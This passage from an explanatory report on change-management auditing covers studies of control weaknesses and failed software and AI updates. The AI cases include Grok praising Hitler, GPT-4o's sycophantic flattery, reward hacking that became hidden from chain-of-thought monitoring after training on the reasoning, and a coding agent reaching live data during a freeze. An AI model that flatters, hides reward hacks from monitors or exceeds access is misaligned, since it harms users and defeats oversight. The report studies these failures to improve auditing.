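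A statistical study can record two companies with identical change management as one weak company with a misstatement and one sound company without. For example, two manufacturers might both let programmers skip the old test cases. At the first, a change breaks the three-way match in May, and the company overpays suppliers by $4 million. Its auditor finds the overpayments in January, asks how they happened, and reports a material weakness in change management. At the second, by luck, no change breaks anything. Its auditor checks 25 signed forms and reports that the controls are effective.

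Klamm and Watson's comparison looks exposed to this problem, since it links weaknesses and misstatements reported in the same period.

Donelson and colleagues avoided much of this problem by looking only at fraud that became public after the auditor had reported on the controls. They collected 14,093 control opinions from 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 reported a material weakness, and looked for fraud revealed in the following three years. The shortest gap between the report and the revelation was 40 days, and the average was 526. They matched 1,406 of the firm-years with a material weakness to similar firm-years from companies that had reported none.

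Fraud came to light after 2.49 percent of the firm-years with a control weakness (about 35 cases) and 0.92 percent of the others (about 13). The result held without the cases in which prosecutors or investors had mentioned the weakness in their complaint, so the difference was not only due to disclosures attracting investigators.

So control weaknesses in general seem to predict some problems that have not yet been discovered. Donelson and colleagues also mention research by Feng and Li in which companies with weaknesses had more than twice the restatement rate of others, even with the mechanical cases excluded.

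The fraud study offers little support for the case for IT controls, because the effect came entirely from entity-level weaknesses, such as unqualified accounting staff or trouble with subsidiaries. Donelson and colleagues list no IT category among these, so a company whose only weakness was in IT went into the process-level group, for which they found no significant link with fraud. However, that group mixes IT with every kind of accounting process. The outcome was also fraud, mostly by top managers, who can invent sales without relying on a badly tested software release.

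### Who reports a weakness

Companies are supposed to disclose every material weakness that exists at year-end, but many don't. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and were later shown to have had weak controls at the time of the errors. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness during the misstatement period, and the share was falling.

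Rice and Weber found that larger companies, clients of the largest audit firms and companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report their control weaknesses. Companies in poor financial health and those whose auditors put in more effort were more likely to report them.

The group without reported weaknesses contains many companies with bad controls, so a real effect will look smaller than it is. Selective reporting of weaknesses can also make an effect appear where none exists.

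Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have bad change management, and that it has no effect on their accounts. Financial trouble does, and it affects 30 percent of companies whether their change management is good or bad. Troubled companies have a 10 percent chance of a misstatement and healthy ones a 2 percent chance. Among the companies with bad change management, 60 percent of the troubled ones report it, compared with 20 percent of the healthy ones. The 32 companies that report it, 18 of them troubled, then have an average misstatement rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the other 968. A researcher with enough data would wrongly conclude that bad change management raises misstatements by half, when the difference arises because troubled companies are more likely to report it.

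Adjusting for financial health would remove the false effect in this example. It wouldn't correct for a cause the researcher can't observe, such as a more thorough auditor, who would find both more errors and more weaknesses.

Some weaknesses never enter the data because companies fix them before year-end. Audit Analytics (2007), whose database most of these researchers use, noted that many companies restated their accounts, fixed the control in time and then reported that their controls were effective. Companies also face little penalty for not reporting weaknesses. Global Compliance News reported that in a later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, only 134 of 659 restating companies had reported weaknesses beforehand. The American Accounting Association added that the companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized.

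Reporting also changes over time for reasons that have little to do with companies' systems. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the number of larger US listed companies with IT weaknesses fell from 102 (3.6 percent) in 2004 to 41 (less than 1 percent) by 2009. Reports of other weaknesses fell even faster. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) gives the rate of adverse control opinions as 16.9 percent in 2004 and around 2 percent by 2009. Companies may have improved their controls or, as Westland also suggests, become better at convincing their auditors.

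Boritz, Hayes and Lim (2012), in *On IT Control Weaknesses in Auditors’ Reports on Internal Control*, read auditors' reports from 2004 to 2009 and found a significant drop in reported IT weaknesses after 2006, mainly at the Big Four. In 2007, the PCAOB replaced its standard for internal control audits with one that put more emphasis on entity-level controls. Boritz and colleagues attribute the drop to how the Big Four responded to the new standard, not to better systems at their clients.

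They also found that the link between IT weaknesses and misstatements depended on the type of auditor and on whether the report came before or after the change. The results of the earlier studies may therefore not apply to what auditors have reported since, because Klamm and Watson used the first year of reporting and Li and colleagues used the first three.

IT issues have recently become more common again among companies with material weaknesses. KPMG found them at 31 percent of these companies in 2021 and 58 percent in 2025. Deloitte, citing Audit Analytics, put the share with a technology component at 61 percent in December 2025. KPMG attributes the rise partly to companies having more IT systems in scope, so the difference between 2021 and 2025 reflects a change in what auditors examine as well as any change in the controls.

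Reported weaknesses also depend on the individual auditor. *The effect of auditor IT expertise on internal controls* (Haislip, Peters and Richardson, 2016) found that auditors with more IT expertise reported fewer weaknesses, both in IT and elsewhere. Their clients may have fixed problems earlier on good advice. Whatever the reason, two companies with the same systems could end up in different groups because they hired different auditors.

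### Separating change management from access

Researchers don't seem to have published a study that isolates change management from access. Li and colleagues came closest, dividing IT weaknesses into data processing integrity (which included developing and changing programs), system access and security, and system structure and usage. Weaknesses in processing integrity had the largest effect on forecast errors, significantly larger than that of access weaknesses. This is the best statistical support for the idea that change management matters in its own right.

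This isn't strong support, because the processing category also included companies with a poorly functioning control framework, which could cause many kinds of errors. The three categories also had only 40 firm-years between them. Weaknesses in system structure appeared to make forecasts significantly more accurate, which is hard to believe and suggests that a few unusual companies may account for the results.

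*The Cost Stickiness of Information Technology Material Weaknesses* (Navarro, Robb and colleagues, 2020) used matched samples and a similar classification. After companies fixed their weaknesses, the extra audit fees were highest overall where the problem had been processing integrity. Fees reflect how much work auditors thought they had to do, or how much they could charge for it, but they don't show whether the accounts were wrong.

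Other researchers have measured outcomes closer to the computer systems. In *Linking Operational IT Failures to IT Control Weaknesses*, Benaroch and Chernobai (2015) studied 212 failures that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. They linked each type of failure to a different set of IT weaknesses, as one would expect if the type of weakness matters. Westland estimated that an adverse control opinion raises the frequency of security breaches by about 8.5 percent, but found that the opinions were poor at identifying weaknesses behind hacking and malware. Westland's study is mostly relevant to access, because a stolen laptop or a leaked customer list has little to do with whether the programs calculate correctly.

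In a newer study, *Predicting Internal Control Over Financial Reporting Quality*, Navarro‐Velez, Roberts and colleagues built a score for how likely a company is to have a material weakness. The score predicts both weaknesses and restatements. It could help find companies that don't disclose their weaknesses, but it isn't specific to IT.

The disclosures make it difficult to study change management weaknesses separately. Appel (2023) reported in Compliance Week that the software company Qualtrics disclosed a single weakness for 2022 that covered its IT risk assessment, access, change management and process-level controls. People outside the company could not tell which of these mattered.

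There are also too few cases. Hermanson and colleagues found 32 change management weaknesses. If each was at a different company, and later fraud occurred at the rate in the fraud study, the expected number of fraud cases would be 0.8, compared with 0.3 for a matched group.

### What would test the claim about later versions

An auditor who relies on a test of an earlier version of a program, or on the company's own tests of a changed control, wants to know whether good change management keeps the next version reliable. The archival studies instead compare whole companies over whole years, and mostly show that companies with severe, publicly disclosed IT problems have less reliable financial reporting. They don't show that the other companies' software is reliable, because many of those companies have lesser deficiencies and some have material weaknesses they didn't report.

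Even a well-established effect of change management on control failures wouldn't establish how often controls break when change management is good. If bad change management tripled the rate of broken controls, the rate under good change management could be one version in 30 or one in 30,000, and an auditor would view those rates very differently.

A direct test would require studying individual changes. Researchers could recruit companies like the manufacturer and write test cases for their important automated controls, including the invoice with no receipt. The programmers would never see these cases. The researchers would assign each change at random to the company's normal process or to a stricter one, in which a second person reviews the code and someone reruns all the old tests. Access rules would be the same for both groups.

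After every release, the researchers would run the hidden cases on a copy of the new version and tell the company at once if something had broken. Because they would test every version the same way, the results wouldn't depend on what the company or its auditor chose to disclose. With random assignment, overworked finance departments would affect both groups equally.

In the FCA's British data, 1.6 percent of changes caused an incident, which gives a rough idea of how large a study would have to be. The researchers would need about 2,900 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1.6 to 0.8 percent. That is a year's changes at 15 companies like the manufacturer. But most incidents are outages, and changes that break an accounting control are probably much rarer. Detecting a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 percent would take about 23,500 changes per group, or a year's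 changes at nearly 120 such companies.

Because the programmers would work on both kinds of change, they might also start repeating the old tests out of habit on changes that don't require it, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Switching whole companies to the stricter process on random dates would reduce this problem but require even more companies.

A cheaper study could skip the random assignment and test what auditors rely on. Auditors would grade the file for each change as they normally do, without knowing the results of the hidden cases. The researchers would count how many versions with complete files had a broken control. If they found none in 3,000, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 0.1 percent. If they found 30, a company that released 400 changes a year, all with complete files, could expect about four of them to break a control.

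## Case reports of changes that failed, in software and in AI services

Case reports can show how a particular change went wrong, which studies of whole companies can't. Regulators and companies have published accounts of failed changes to trading software, security software and AI services. None of these was an accounting system, but the companies needed to control changes to them much as the manufacturer controls changes to its purchasing program.

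In some cases, an employee bypassed the change process. In others, the company had a process but didn't apply it to that kind of change. In others still, staff followed the process and the bad change went live anyway. An auditor who checks a sample of change files, the access lists and the production log has a good chance of finding the first problem, some chance of finding the second and very little chance of finding the third.

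### Changes that bypassed review

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which also answers posts on the social network X. Anyone who can edit Grok's system prompt can change its answers within minutes, without training a new model.

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and xAI removed it. On May 14, somebody edited the prompt to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the edit had circumvented its code review process for prompts.

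A sample of approved requests would have missed both edits, since neither went through approval. But an auditor could have asked who was able to put a new prompt into production, and then had one of those people try to do it alone in a test copy. The same test in March, after the first incident, would probably have exposed the weakness that somebody used in May, though xAI didn't explain how that person got around the review. An administrator may have briefly switched off the review requirement, in which case the auditor would have needed the history of its settings.

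xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's prompts. Outsiders can now spot a suspicious edit, as long as the published text is the same as the text the live system sends to the model.

The Replit incident was similar, in that the coding agent could reach live data during a freeze that no technical control enforced.

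### A release that missed one server

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because a technician had copied new code to seven servers instead of eight. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the details.

The code was for SMARS, a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors that was due to start that day. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that had once switched the old function on.

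Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold, so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would send orders without stopping.

On August 1, the eighth server received 212 customer orders carrying the flag. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades covering 397 million shares, and it eventually lost roughly $10 million for each of those minutes. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which reactivated Power Peg on those as well.

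Knight had no written procedures for developing and installing code on SMARS, although other groups at the firm had them. It didn't require a second technician to check an installation. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the episode.

An auditor might still have passed the records for this release. The new code worked, and the request, approval and test form would have looked the same whether the technician copied it to seven servers or eight. Comparing the program on each server with the approved version would have exposed the mistake, but only in the few days between the start of the installation on July 27 and the disaster. The missing procedure would have been much easier to catch, because an auditor who asked at any time in the previous year how Knight installed code on SMARS would have learned that it had no written procedure and that nobody checked the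 work.

A market-access rule required Knight to assess its controls in 2011, and the firm largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Knight's later reviews didn't consider whether it needed controls over installing code or over unused code left on its servers. An outside auditor who starts from the client's own list of controls can easily overlook missing controls in the same way.

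The eighth server also shows a weakness in benchmarking. Its compilation date and hash would have matched an earlier baseline because its program hadn't changed, but the meaning of the flag on the incoming orders had.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also installed the code in stages over several days, which is usually good practice but didn't help here, presumably because orders for the new program didn't arrive until August 1.

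### A content update that didn't count as code

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the machine. Between releases of new sensor code, CrowdStrike sends out content files that define what the sensor should detect.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor with a new template for detecting certain attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, partly because every test file and the first live content files had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

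On July 19, CrowdStrike released a content file with a real criterion in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's validation program had checked the file beforehand, but it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and it took until July 29 for about 99 percent of sensors to come back online.

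CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases on the template and stress-tested it on several operating systems, but with only one content file. It didn't run every later file through the sensor's code before release. This is close to carrying a baseline forward, and it failed because the July file used a field that earlier files had left as a wildcard.

CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages but sent content files to all customers at once. If it had sent the July file to 1 percent of customers first and waited an hour, only those customers' computers would have crashed. After the incident, it began releasing content in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and gave customers more control over when they receive it.

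CrowdStrike describes these content files as configuration data, not code, so an auditor who asked for a list of code releases would not have seen the failed change. GAO's definition counts edits to configuration settings as changes, so it would have included the content files. The auditor could then have compared the two release procedures and seen that the one for content files did not roll them out in stages. Finding the mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs would have taken a much more technical examination, and CrowdStrike's engineers had missed it for five months.

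xAI's third incident resembles both of these. Late on July 7, 2025, it updated some code that ran before a question reached Grok. The update revived old instructions that xAI had stopped using, including one to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. For 16 hours Grok echoed extremist posts on X, and some of its replies praised Hitler. xAI said that the language model itself was unaffected.

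xAI didn't say what review this update had received, so placing it among the changes outside the process is partly a guess. The controls it had announced in May were about edits to the prompt, and this was a change to the surrounding code. An auditor who looked only at new models and prompt edits wouldn't have had it on the list. Comparing the complete text that reached the model before and after the update would have revealed the old instructions, just as searching Knight's servers for unused code would have turned up Power Peg.

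### Mistakes in the training setup

Some changes go wrong before a model reaches any user. One such mistake is letting the training reward depend on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to check for reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The reasoning works somewhat like a log, and training on it can make it a less complete one.

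Google estimated the effect from an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

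In a comparable run where the reward was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the decline.

Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning, in models that it released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the incidents from Anthropic's own reports. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01 percent of samples.

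Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If so, this also belongs with the changes that no process covered. Looking at what the reward function actually received would have helped an auditor much more than approval forms, and Redwood Research thinks checking 100 random samples would probably have been enough. The arithmetic supports this. If 8 percent of samples are faulty, the chance of drawing 100 without a faulty one is 0.92^100, or about 0.02 percent. With 25 samples it is still only 12 percent. For the rarer error, though, 100 samples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of including even one case.

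Redwood Research also suggests changing only the reasoning in some episodes and checking whether the score changes. If it does, the reward function has access to the reasoning. An auditor could run this test on thousands of episodes without reading any of them, and the test doesn't depend on anyone's records.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, is a clear example of a bad change that went through a full release process. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the process did not stop it.

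By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, it trains a base model on examples of good answers. It then has the model write answers to many prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one new model.

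Most of the steps in the manufacturer's change process have a counterpart here:

| Step | What OpenAI did for GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Test the parts | Tried the candidate improvements individually, and each looked beneficial |
| Test the whole | Ran its standard evaluations on the new model, with generally good results |
| Expert check | Had experienced staff talk to the model, some of whom felt that something was slightly off |
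| User trial | Gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it |
| Release decision | Weighed the experts' doubts against the other results and launched |
| Release | Rolled the update out on April 24 and 25, then monitored it |
| Rollback | Edited the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the old version on April 28 |

OpenAI also had safety evaluations that could block a launch. These mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, with some tests of how the model answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

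One of the changes added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Others concerned more recent data and the model's memory of its users. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how harmless changes can combine this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 10 points higher than a flattering one. One change adds 6 points to flattering answers, and another adds 5. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 4 or 5 points, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 1, so training pushes the model toward flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the real scores.

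OpenAI did test the combination, but none of its deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process didn't yet include that work. The manufacturer's tester made the same kind of mistake when she tried four invoices in yen but none without a receipt.

The user trial also had a weakness, because one of its measures was how often users pressed thumbs up, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same signal. A test is much weaker evidence when it measures what the developer has been optimizing. A sycophantic model could be expected to do well in a short trial, because users can enjoy flattery even if it is bad for them.

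Some expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the favorable numbers from every other check. It went with the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

An audit of change management would probably not have caught the problem. An auditor checking the file against OpenAI's procedures would probably have found nothing missing, and so no deviation as the term is usually defined. Testing came before the release, several groups took part, and somebody with authority considered the objections. Many of the manufacturer's 400 changes get far less scrutiny.

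A more demanding auditor could have found the gap without using the model. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Comparing it with the list of deployment tests would have shown that no test covered this requirement. The auditor could also have asked which results could stop a launch. OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases, and the experts' impressions had no fixed weight. These faults are in the design of the process, so a sample of completed files wouldn't reveal them, however large it was.

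Even that auditor would have learned only that sycophancy could get through testing. Many other requirements in the Model Spec may also have lacked a test at the time without causing any trouble.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. An auditor could test this commitment by finding proposed launches where testers had doubts and checking whether OpenAI went ahead. If it did every time, the commitment probably has little effect on launch decisions.

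OpenAI also didn't announce the update proactively, because it expected the update to be fairly subtle, and its release notes contained too little information about what had changed. In April 2025, a customer waiting for a notice, like the manufacturer's email about the new version of its payroll program, might therefore have had no reason to test anything. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

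### Two sets of faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three separate faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made the models give worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is the company's explanation of the faults. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each needs its own adjustments to produce equivalent answers.

The first fault, introduced on August 5, sent some requests to the wrong servers. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made the problem much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that, at its peak, the fault affected 16 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the second fault put odd characters or broken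 code into some answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality output more often than it should have.

Anthropic's own checks missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its evaluation scores may barely change. Anthropic found the problems through users' complaints and later added tests to its deployment process.

An auditor could have sampled the load-balancing change and found nothing wrong with its documentation. It was a routine operations change, and nobody expected it to affect the answers. A customer who had chosen a fixed snapshot of Claude would also have received the worse answers.

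Anthropic had more trouble in spring 2026, this time with Claude Code, its programming tool. Users complained for weeks, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It had tested this and accepted a slight loss of quality, but users disagreed, and it reversed the decision on April 7.
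- On March 26, it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. It took the line out on April 20, after a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop in one of them.

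The March 26 bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The prompt line had gone through weeks of internal testing. A change file for either change would therefore have looked excellent.

An auditor might have noticed that many of Anthropic's staff were using a version meant for testing new features, not the one its customers had. An internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Testing a copy proves little about production if the two differ, so comparing them is a normal part of testing change management. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

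Anthropic also repeated the code review with AI models. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. An automated reviewer's approval can therefore mean different things a few months apart, depending on the reviewer's version and how much of the code it could see.

### When a direct test would have helped

Testing the live system once a year would have missed most of these faults because they didn't last long. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was live for about five days, so a test at a random moment in 2025 would have had a 1.4 percent chance of falling within that period. For xAI's fault in July, which lasted 16 hours, the chance was about 0.2 percent.

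At Knight and CrowdStrike, by contrast, there was time to find the fault. Power Peg had been broken for seven years, since 2005, and the CrowdStrike sensor had been missing the 21st value for five months, since February 2024. Running Power Peg in a test copy, or putting a real criterion in the 21st field, could have exposed the fault. The right test was hard to think of because Power Peg was no longer in use and no content file had yet used the field.

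### How far these reports can be trusted

The SEC's order on Knight is the strongest of these accounts because an outside investigator wrote it. However, the order is part of a settlement in which Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

The AI companies mostly investigated themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparison of its account with the evaluation results or the testers' notes, so the conclusion that it followed its process depends largely on OpenAI's own statements. A company can also choose the least embarrassing explanation. Blaming one employee suggests that everyone else behaved properly, and blaming an infrastructure bug suggests that the model is fine. Both explanations may be true, but an auditor wouldn't accept either from a client without seeing records.

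Outsiders could check part of what happened in the Claude Code case using users' own records, which Anthropic didn't control. InfoQ (2026) describes an analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first toward editing code first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation well, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported.

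Somebody also noticed each of these cases and wrote about it in detail. A $460 million trading loss or a chatbot praising Hitler is hard to miss, but an update that made a model assign 2 percent more invoices to the wrong account might never be reported. Companies also rarely publish long explanations of updates that worked, so the number of cases in each group doesn't show how often each kind of failure happens.

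OpenAI's post comes closest to giving a total number of changes, since it mentions five major updates to GPT-4o. If the April update was one of the five and the other four were sound, the observed failure rate is 20 percent. With so few updates, a 90 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 percent to 66 percent.

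## Measurements of how AI models change after an audit

To find out how much AI models change in ordinary use, researchers ask them the same questions at different times and compare the answers.

In an early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that these were explicitly different versions. A new version can be expected to behave differently, so an auditor has more reason to worry when a model changes but keeps its name.

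### The same audit a year later

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI hiring tools they use, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether such a result stays accurate that long when an outside provider owns the model.

Facchini prompted each model to act as a venture capitalist and decide whether to invest in a startup that makes a language-learning tool, and how many euros to invest. Only the founder's name and university changed between calls. The 36 names signal gender and origin. Three of the six universities are elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and the other three are less famous ones in the same countries. Facchini ran each of the 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model.

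Facchini did this in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, making 248,400 calls in total. Most of the calls came in the last round, when six models each judged six different startups.

By September 2026, providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated snapshot that customers could still request by the same name. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, with byte-for-byte identical prompts, it gave them €12,966 more. Measured in standard deviations, the advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37, about four fifths of its earlier size.

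The strength of the evidence for that drop depends on whether calls or names are treated as independent observations. If calls are, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.029 after correcting for the nine effects Facchini tested). Using the 36 names is better for drawing conclusions about founders in general, but the drop could then easily be due to chance (p = 0.084 even before the correction). The evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern of the nine effects (p = 0.005), which also cover gender, origin and the university's country, though no single effect passes the stricter test.

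When Facchini repeated the test after five weeks, the advantage GPT-4.1 gave elite founders hardly moved, from 0.37 to 0.38, which supports the idea that something changed during the year. Other models were less steady over the same five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same model name. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so it is unclear how much of this is ordinary variation.

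### A changed service and a replaced model

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can go out of date. In version drift, the provider delivers the same model differently, for example by altering the servers, a safety filter or a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Google openly replaced a model on October 8, 2026, when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

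In the manufacturer's three-way match, version drift would correspond to an edited setting and product drift to a new program. The manufacturer's auditor can tell these apart by inspecting the system, but a customer who sees only a model's answers can't. Facchini suspects version drift in GPT-4.1, and OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect output. But no document dates such a change to that year, and the 2025 responses include no record of which model produced them, so OpenAI could instead have replaced the model behind the name.

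To measure product drift, Facchini compared each original model with its successor:

| Provider | Extra euros for elite founders, original | Successor | Strength of evidence for a change in this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 | 24,987 | Weak after correction, but both measured on the same day |
| Google | 32,141 | 21,051 | Moderate, measured a year apart |
| DeepSeek | 31,421 | 75,055 | Strong, measured a year apart |
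| Mistral | 24,084 | 19,691 | None |

DeepSeek's advantage for elite founders also changed form. The original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 percentage points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. The overall advantage more than doubled, but an auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would report that it had shrunk by two thirds.

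Every model favored elite founders in every run on the original startup, so an auditor's finding that these models favor elite graduates would still have been right a year later, although most figures for the size of the bias would have been wrong. This is some reason to trust old findings about a bias's direction more than those about its size. However, Facchini chose this effect partly because it was large and common to all the models, so a smaller bias, or one found in only one model, might not last as well. The extra money for French names, for instance, was 0.30 standard deviations in GPT-4.1 in 2025 and had disappeared by 2026.

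Providers may not warn customers in time to repeat an audit. Facchini read six companies' public documents and found that they promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months, but each gave three months for its model in the study. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

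### From the evaluated version to the served one

Suppose the manufacturer's auditor wants to know whether a developer's safety report describes the model that now reads the company's invoices. The auditor needs to know exactly which version the developer evaluated and whether the developer's servers are running that version.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked whether outsiders can make this link. They scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions about version names, change notices, safety reports and similar matters. They also scored seven hosts, companies that run models on their own servers, often other developers' models. The results for the nine developers get worse as the questions get closer to what the auditor needs:

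| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Version identifiers in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to choose a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias stands for | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

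OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't identify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot, and it gets only partial credit because some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. An outsider also has to rely on the company's statement that its servers run the snapshot it names.

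An alias is a general name that the provider can point at a new version at any time. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and the model behind it went through ten documented releases in 19 months. If the manufacturer had used that alias, its own software would have shown no change during those 19 months. An auditor comparing the settings with last year's would have found the same name and might have carried the old test result forward.

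Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Replicate, has a better system. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who writes down the hash can check later whether the deployment is identical, much as the manufacturer can compare a live program with the approved one. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version whose hash it displays, and a hash doesn't cover a filter that runs somewhere else. But Replicate's system shows that fixed, checkable versions are practical in a commercial service.

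Abraham and Bucknall counted only what an outsider could find in public documents or by using the services normally. A developer may well have an internal record linking each evaluation to the files on its servers, and an auditor with access to that record could perhaps check the link in a day. The zero in the last row therefore shows that outsiders can't confirm the link, not that the developers evaluated one model and served another. One person did all the scoring, though a co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score.

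Outsiders may also be unable to fill the gap with their own tests, because six of the nine developers have contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it.

### What the changelogs contain

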